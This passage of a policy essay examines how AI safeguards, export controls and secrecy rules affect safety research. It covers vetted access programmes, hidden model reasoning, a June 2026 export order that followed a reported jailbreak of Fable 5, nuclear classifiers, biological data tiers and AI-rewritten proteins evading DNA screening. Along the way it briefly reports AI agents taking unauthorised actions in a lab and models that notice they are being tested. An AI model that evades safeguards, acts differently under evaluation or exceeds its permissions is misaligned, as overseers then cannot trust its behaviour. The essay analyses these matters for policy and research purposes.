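| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Organisations and individuals | Most defensive security work, and a specialised cyber model for some users after further approval |
| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

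Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, is fairly easy to get. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a two-day target for decisions, and an individual mainly needs a paid plan, government-issued identification and a description of the work. Red Team Access requires background checks on staff and evidence such as professional certifications or an accreditation. The target for those decisions is two weeks, but reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Even approved users may have some legitimate work blocked by mistake, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

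None of these programmes has a category for alignment research (work on whether models reliably follow their intended goals) or for research on social harms such as discrimination. Anthropic's cyber programme covers an organisation's own code and systems, and independent bug hunting. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that organisations whose main business fell outside defence might not be eligible. A university can apply, but a laboratory that measures how well AI agents carry out attacks does not fit neatly into the applicant types listed for Red Team Access, which are in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams.

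The version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* written for the since-replaced GPT-5.5 models limits work to systems that applicants own or have explicit permission to test. The "red teaming" it supports therefore means attacking computer networks, and presumably excludes jailbreaking OpenAI's own model. As under OpenAI's ordinary terms, an organisation that breaks the programme's terms must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims, but the usual limits on liability don't apply. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers", but it admits only selected institutions.

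Approval would not solve every problem for an alignment researcher, because these programmes relax safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A model that refuses to help with an experiment on deception could still refuse after the researcher was approved.

### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide this text or show only a summary, partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A rival can train its model to imitate answers alone, but the model can learn much more if the examples also include the intermediate steps. Developers also have a safety reason to hide the reasoning, since a rival might copy the capabilities without adding comparable safeguards.

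The reasoning is also some of the best evidence about why a model did something. In the UK study, Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. They measured how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the Opus 4.5 preview, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

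GPT-5 scored zero, which could mean that it never considered the possibility or that it did so only in text the evaluators couldn't see. Souly and colleagues note that GPT-5 also wrote less text that they could see when it used tools, which left them with even less evidence. A government institute working with unreleased models could not settle the question, so a university group with an ordinary account has little chance.

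A summary of a model's reasoning can show roughly how the model reached its answer, but a researcher looking for deception may need one odd sentence that the summary would leave out. The full text is also imperfect evidence, because it may not reflect everything that influenced the answer. The outside assessors now working with OpenAI can read some raw reasoning, but most independent researchers cannot.

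Companies also try to block distillation directly. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests that looked like distillation. A safety researcher might collect thousands of answers from one model and train a small model on them, to see whether an unwanted trait passes from one to the other. This could look the same to a classifier as a competitor's copying. It is unclear how often such research gets blocked.

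### When strict safeguards are worth the cost

The case for strict safeguards is strong where a single mistake could do great damage. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and a criminal with the same access could use it to look for new ones. Wrongly blocking a defender usually delays their work, while failing to block an attacker could affect thousands of people.

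Let *p* be the chance that a request is misuse, *H* the harm from answering a misuser, and *C* the harm from blocking an innocent user. Blocking does less harm on average than answering when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *C*, a company should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being misuse. It would then be right to block 100 similar requests even if 98 of them were innocent.

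The result depends on *H*, which varies greatly between topics. Working attack code can do serious harm, so a high rate of false blocks may be justified, especially when defenders can get approval within days. Reformatting the scenarios for a safety test can do almost no harm, so even a slight hindrance to the researcher is unjustified. A company may also underestimate *C*, because the public bears most of the loss when an outside researcher fails to find a flaw.

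Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make these safeguards less of an obstacle for some researchers. They run without a company's classifiers and show their full reasoning, and researchers can retrain them to remove unhelpful refusals. Someone who needs a tool to sort transcripts or write test questions may lose little by using one.

They are a poorer substitute when the work needs the most capable model. Pogorelec reports that, according to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm tested Mythos 5.2 against other leading models, and every one of them missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. A defender without access to Mythos might leave those bugs unfixed.

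Researchers also cannot use an open model to find out whether Fable weakens its answers to certain users or whether GPT-6 recognises a test. Safeguards may obstruct research most on models like these, because Anthropic has tended to set the widest margins on its most capable public models and relax them later. By the time the false-positive rate on one model has fallen, the company may already have released a newer model with its own margin.

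## Export controls and researchers' access to models

The public could not use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the model's safeguards, the US government had placed Fable 5 under an export control, a rule normally used to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The order covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, so it also applied to people who test models to make them safer, including some Anthropic staff.

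### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main US system of export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An exporter needs a government licence when the item is sensitive enough for the country, customer or purpose involved.

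BIS can also tell a single company, by private letter, that a certain export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, and that they often come before broader public rules. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation.

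An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations treat it as sent to the country that person comes from, and call this a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, release includes letting the person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or explaining it in speech or writing. An American laboratory can therefore need a licence to show a document containing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office.

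Universities mostly avoid this problem through two exclusions. The regulations do not cover published information, apart from some encryption software. They also do not cover technology or software that comes from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* put a large segment of academic research in this category.

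The notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* set two limits on the research exclusion. The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled technology supplied for the research. It also stops applying to results that the researchers decide to keep restricted. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns its staff that they lose the exclusion if they give a sponsor the right to approve publication or accept limits on which nationalities can join the team.

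The limit on restricted results is awkward for safety research, where withholding a result can be the responsible choice. Suppose a team studying deception trains a model to deceive people, then decides the model is too dangerous to release. The weights would remain subject to the regulations unless the team posted them online. The team would not need a licence unless BIS controlled that kind of model, but its university's lawyers would have to check whether it did.

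### Open weights, private weights and chatbots

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a researcher in Lagos or a Chinese student in Boston can download and study them without a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the one licensing category written for model weights has so far not covered open-weight models, because nobody can contain them after publication.

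Suppose a company gives a private copy of its weights to a foreign interpretability researcher at an American university. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes weights as the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Handing them over is probably a release, and the research exclusion would not cover it because the weights would be an input to the research.

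BIS does not generally control model weights, which protects this arrangement. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that put some weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. As of June 2026, a company therefore needed a licence to share weights only if the recipient or purpose was restricted for some other reason, or if BIS had told it by letter that it needed one.

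The university group would be in a better position if it had trained the weights itself and meant to publish them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018), material can count as published before it appears if researchers share it with foreign co-authors, or with others doing fundamental research, as part of submitting it for publication.

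It is much less clear whether someone who uses a closed model through a website or API receives an export, since the user gets the model's answers but not its weights. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

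Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best opposing argument, which rests on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. The essay replies that BIS already faces this problem with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly recover a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign person the compiled version as a deemed export.

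Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might itself be controlled "technology", whether or not the model is. That could justify controlling some answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that the company's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

If access to a controlled model counts as a release, a Canadian doctoral student at an American university may need a licence to send the model a single prompt, even for a study that the student will publish in full.

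### The June 2026 order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that it had informed the government of the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

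Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reported the findings to administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came at 5.21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost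 access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a senior official's description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

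Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The company tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and reached a similar view. Anthropic had asked for her review, so neither assessment was fully independent, but others who have the report can easily repeat a test on named public models.

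On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, puts the number at about 100. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations from the controls. Fable 5 remained under export controls until Lutnick lifted the remaining ones on 30 June, and it returned on 1 July.

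Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments.

### What the letter required and what Anthropic chose

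Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not have verified hundreds of millions of users in an evening, and a mistake could have brought criminal penalties. Reddie adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical reasons seem sufficient to explain it.

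| Who wanted to use the models | Did the 12 June letter require a licence? | What changed on 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| An American researcher outside Anthropic | No, but Anthropic's shutdown cut off access | Mythos 5 returned for approved organisations only |
| A foreign employee of Anthropic in the United States | Yes | No licence needed for Mythos 5, but still needed for Fable 5 |
| A foreign student at an American university | Yes | No change, unless the university was on the approved list |
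| A safety institute abroad | Yes | No change |

Between 26 and 30 June, under the letter's wording, Anthropic's foreign staff could work with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but not with Fable 5, whose safeguards had caused the dispute. So they could have studied the underlying model but not tested the filters around it.

Anthropic might respond differently to a second order. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it can sort users by nationality next time, American researchers could keep their access and foreign ones would lose theirs. A shutdown would then harm research less overall, but nearly all the harm would fall on foreign students and institutes abroad.

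### Who lost safety work

Foreign employees could most directly claim to have lost safety work, because some of them build and test Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein warned that an export control on model weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

It is hard to name anyone who lost access because of the order. A Reuters report, carried by The Express Tribune as *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, listed prominent Anthropic staff born abroad, including the co-founder Chris Olah and the philosopher Amanda Askell, but Reuters could not establish their citizenship. A rumour also spread that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had lost access. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* corrects the rumour. Karpathy has a green card, so he is not a foreign person under the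 rules.

Anthropic also trained and tested a new classifier against the reported technique before the end of June, although its foreign staff were under the ban for most of that time. The work might have gone faster with them, but nobody has published evidence that the ban delayed it or that any other safety project at the company stopped.

Fortune (2026) reported a longer-term prediction by Gary Marcus that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China. Such departures would hurt safety teams along with everyone else, but there is no documented case of a researcher leaving because of the order.

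The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more access to lose. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists AISI among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. After 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI continue this work. Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British MP, as saying that British researchers had been studying the model and no longer could. Carns named no team or project, and no published account identifies an AISI test that the order stopped.

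ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI access beforehand, although comparable American organisations had it. This was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not been able to access before release. The controls had ended two months earlier, so the June order did not require Anthropic to withhold access, and Anthropic has not explained why it did.

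The order may still have influenced the decision, though this is a guess. Under threat of renewed controls, Anthropic had just promised to work with the government on protocols for future models, and a cautious company might avoid sending an unreleased model abroad. But as TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out, one withheld model may be a single decision rather than a policy, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month.

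Other testers may not make up for AISI's absence, whatever its cause. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August, AISI's testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. A lasting ban on foreign access could prevent findings like that.

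The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The order accounts for less than three weeks of that delay, and the cause of the rest is unclear. Several private evaluators had tested Fable before launch, but none is known to have abandoned a study because of the shutdown.

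Cyber defenders made the loudest complaint. About 100 security professionals, from universities and from companies such as Nvidia and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders while rivals advanced. They also wrote that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that defenders used several other models every day.

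The claim that the ban did little to stop attackers is hard to fully reconcile with the claim that it badly hurt defenders. If other models find the same bugs as Mythos, the ban did little to stop attackers but also did little harm to defenders. If Mythos finds bugs that no other model does, defenders lost something valuable and the government had more reason to worry. Other models probably match Mythos on much of the routine work but fall short on the hardest tasks. Nobody has named a vulnerability that stayed open because a defender lost access in June.

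### The security case

The government had good reason to take a reported bypass seriously. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a serious failure in Fable's filters would give the public something close to Mythos. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sacks wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails". In April, AISI had found that an earlier preview of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

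Officials also had to decide before they knew how far the bypass went. Anthropic's full comparison with other models came later, and a company's assurance about its own product is weak evidence at that stage. The argument for suspending a suspicious account before investigating it therefore also supports a quick, temporary shutdown here, even on uncertain evidence.

But it supports suspending access for everyone, or for the risky tasks, and the government restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Restricting access by nationality makes more sense as protection against foreign intelligence services or rival laboratories. However, Anthropic already blocked access from adversary countries, and a capable intelligence service can probably borrow an American's account. Most likely, the government chose nationality because export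 law was the fastest tool available and applies only to foreigners.

The legal grounds are a poor fit for such a broad order. Commerce relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

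In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before Congress. He said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI is responsible for such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, did not have to sign off. Four House members from both parties had already asked for the technical evaluations and any comparison with other models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Without those evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew something that Anthropic's tests missed.

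The government has a much stronger case for restricting exports of private weights than for restricting access to chatbots. A company can monitor a chatbot, change its filters and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this once the weights are on someone else's computer. The recipient could also remove the model's trained refusals. Requiring a licence to send the weights of a model like Mythos abroad would guard against an irreversible mistake, and it would affect few safety researchers because hardly any outside the companies have such weights.

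### Whether people will still report flaws

The June order followed directly from a safety test in which Amazon's researchers broke a safeguard. As a result, Anthropic lost its newest product for nearly three weeks. People who find the next flaw, and companies deciding whether to look for one, will know that this happened.

An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak might now hesitate to report it. Someone who reports one to a developer usually expects a patch and perhaps a payment. If the report could instead lead to the model being withdrawn for everyone, a foreign researcher might lose the access their research depends on. A competitor, however, now has more reason to report a flaw in a rival's model, especially to the government.

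A developer's incentive to look for weaknesses in its models depends on how officials treat companies that act on what they find. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access rather than dismissing the flaw as isolated. If companies believe that, they have reason to look harder for flaws and fix them faster. If they instead think the government was already hostile to Anthropic, which it was fighting in court over military use of its models, they may conclude that keeping any written record of a weakness is dangerous.

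Outside reviewers also have reason to be cautious. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that hiring Moussouris had inflamed tensions because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". A reviewer's politics have no bearing on whether a bypass works. If they affect how officials receive a technical review, companies will choose reviewers based on whether officials find them acceptable, and some experts will decline the work.

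Companies' public actions point towards more reporting. When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a programme to receive reports of jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also announced round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. But it took these steps while the government could shut Fable down again, and they do not show how many researchers stayed quiet. It remains unclear whether the order has discouraged reporting.

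A shared severity scale would reduce the risk. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same, but fairly high on ease, because it needed no elaborate prompting. Researchers who could predict the score would have a better idea of how others might respond to a report. This works only if the government also uses the scale. Developers also have an interest in a scale that gives low scores.

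### The Wassenaar precedent

Security researchers had faced this problem before under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on export controls for weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the controls, mainly to restrict the sale of surveillance tools. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, explain that such software is related to vulnerabilities and exploits, which had been unregulated until then. Researchers often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so surveillance firms and the people trying to stop them use the same knowledge.

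In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule to carry out the controls in the United States. Researchers objected that it would cover their private communications. The exclusion for published information did not protect these, because someone who finds a serious flaw normally tells the vendor in confidence and publishes only after a fix is ready. A safety researcher who privately reports a jailbreak to a developer in another country could be in the same position.

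Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls, writes in a post for Luta Security that the 2013 wording threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". But Yang's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Software Export Controls* reported that, during the dispute, Moussouris thought the situation was less dire than outsiders had been led to believe. Both statements can be true, since the American draft never took effect and the worst delays were only predicted.

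In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed its controls so that they would not hinder vulnerability disclosure or the response to cyber incidents (Grooten, 2017, *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*). The change was based on what a person was doing with the technology rather than who they were. The United States adopted its own rule only in 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) address technology sent abroad for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

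This history shows that researchers can win a workable exception, but it took them four years. They were also able to argue against a public draft before any rule bound them in the United States. In June 2026, nobody outside the government and Anthropic saw the order's wording before it took effect, and the order ended before a public debate about exceptions could have changed it. The June letters also made no exception for safety testing or for reporting flaws. They lifted the restrictions for named organisations and their staff, so researchers' access depended on their employer rather than their work.

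### Chips and rented computing power

Export controls on AI have mostly concerned chips, which have a weaker connection to safety research. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting chips in other countries. The remote-access bill that the House passed in January 2026 could limit such rentals because it would let BIS regulate the remote use of controlled items, as Mayer Brown explains.

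A safety group at an American or British university can still buy or rent chips. The controls could affect academics in China, who may depend on their universities' limited supply of advanced chips, and the bill could affect those who rent chips abroad. Much safety research needs far less computing power than training a leading model. A group can study the internal workings of a small open model on a few chips, but would need many more to check whether its findings hold for the largest models.

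There is no documented case of an academic safety group, in China or elsewhere, losing a project because of the chip controls. This may be partly because reporters covering the controls focus on large companies and rarely ask university laboratories what they could not run. If the controls slow Chinese developers, as their supporters intend, they may also help safety research by giving researchers everywhere more time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives.

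## Testing for nuclear and biological danger under secrecy rules

When a tester asks a chatbot how to design a nuclear weapon, a confident, detailed answer might bring someone closer to building one, repeat what is in an encyclopaedia, or be wrong. Only someone who knows how such weapons work can tell which, and in the United States much of that knowledge is secret. In biology more of the knowledge is public, but a tester who compiles correct answers about making a virus more dangerous has written something an attacker could use.

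### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects "restricted data", which is information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits this definition is treated as classified until an Energy Department official decides otherwise. Most other classified government information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be.

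Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it can apply even to information a private person works out from public sources. The regulations narrow it somewhat, because only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information, and only in writing. The regulations also presume that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of nuclear production are unclassified. A tester can therefore grade a chatbot's answers to questions from a reactor engineering course, but not its answers about detailed weapon designs.

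In the main court case, from 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written the article using interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time, and a court temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson think a model's answer could be restricted data for the same reason. They add that a downloadable model's weights might also count if users could extract such information from them.

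A tester probably commits no crime by asking the question. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes passing on restricted data an offence only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that someone will use the data that way. Testing a model for nuclear danger is therefore legally safer than testing it for CSAM, where good intentions are no defence. Publishing the answers would be riskier. Zhang and Henderson read the *Progressive* decision as more or less assuming that the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do harm.

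The bigger obstacle is that researchers have no answer key. Government employees and contractors who know the answers commit an offence if they knowingly give restricted data to an unauthorised person. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* doesn't require a prosecutor to prove that they meant any harm. The classification regulations also forbid them to confirm the technical accuracy of restricted data that has appeared in public. A university group that publishes a model's answer therefore can't ask a weapons scientist to check it, since even saying whether it is right would reveal something.

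Another part of the Code of Federal Regulations (1976) lets private organisations get permits for some restricted data, but these permits exclude data on the design, manufacture and use of weapons, which this test needs.

### The nuclear classifier

That leaves the government to grade the models' answers. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to develop rapid tests of AI models, including tests that use restricted data. NNSA had already begun red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

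After a year of this work, the two organisations built a classifier to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it without giving the company any secrets. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish such conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, used example prompts from NNSA to generate a larger set of synthetic ones, and ran the classifier on them. NNSA then checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and the two organisations repeated the cycle to improve the classifier.

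This worked because the classifier's task is easier than the weapons scientist's. It classifies whether a conversation looks like an attempt to develop a weapon, which doesn't require checking whether the answers are correct. Because the prompts were synthetic, Anthropic also didn't have to show the government its users' conversations.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 prompts. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

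If the classifier's only errors were missing 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, then an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2). A test of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. Flagging none of 80 is a good result, but it is consistent with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4%.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it did produce false positives. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

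Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but gave no error rates for real traffic. Reviewing a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations would give an estimate of the false-positive rate. The share of real weapons seekers the classifier misses is much harder to estimate, because there are probably very few of them and they don't identify themselves. The red teamers are a weak substitute, since they deliberately wrote suspicious prompts.

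Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, objects on more basic grounds. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise security theatre, arguing that the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had nuclear secrets in its training data.

In the *Progressive* case, the government thought that Morland had assembled something dangerous from open sources. The government also classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. A model could in principle also assemble something dangerous from public information. But Anthropic's account doesn't say whether NNSA found that Claude could do this, so a reader can't tell how much danger the classifier prevents.

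### Tiers for biological data

For biology, some researchers want to control the data that developers use to train models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which would apply only to newly created data and leave the vast majority of it open.

| Level | Data covered, in outline | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
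| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | What lets certain animal viruses spread or cross between species | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
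| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Advance screening, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already work with patient records this way, though not for training large AI models.

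There is some evidence that withholding data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But fine-tuning can weaken this protection. When some of the researchers behind the proposal fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting such sequences. Fine-tuning also weakened the protection when Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of image models' training data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data itself for this reason.

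The controls would also affect safety research like that experiment. To find out whether someone could undo a safeguard in a downloadable model, the team had to try it. Repeating the work with newly created level 3 data would require approval and a secure environment. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data should not leave such environments, so other evaluators could not examine the resulting model on their own computers. Researchers could still do the work, but it would take longer, and someone else would decide which questions were worth asking.

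The proposal acknowledges these drawbacks, citing complaints that committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months and sometimes make decisions that seem arbitrary. It calls for guaranteed deadlines, appeals to an independent body, and public money to build a secure platform that small laboratories could use. Without these measures, the controls would favour large institutions that can handle the paperwork, much as companies' vetted access programmes do.

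People working to counter disease would face the same delays. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines how the system would have worked early in that pandemic. The exception would have covered data on the new virus once officials recognised the outbreak, but it is less clear that it would have covered data on related viruses, which vaccine researchers need to study before an outbreak starts.

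The controls might also help some safety researchers. If attackers could not get the data needed to make an open model dangerous, developers would have less reason to keep models closed or surround them with filters. Independent researchers could then study more models directly.

The proposal depends on the assumption that a model needs data on what a virus does to learn the most dangerous abilities, which it acknowledges is unproven. Several existing models predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that approach improves, the upper levels would burden researchers without stopping much misuse. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the group endorsed data controls, which is a weaker commitment than endorsing these five levels.

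### Testing the companies that make DNA

Someone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer still has to make it, and usually orders the DNA from a company. Many of these companies use software that compares each order with known hazards. Microsoft researchers and partners in the biosecurity field tested whether AI could get past this software (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*).

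Researchers used AI to rewrite hazardous proteins so that the sequence changed but the protein might still work, much like paraphrasing a sentence to fool a plagiarism detector. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the total at more than 75,000 variants. Thousands got past the screening, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The team worked with DNA companies and software makers on a patch before publishing. Donlon reports on the engineering site GlobalSpec that the updated tools caught 97% of the sequences rated most dangerous.

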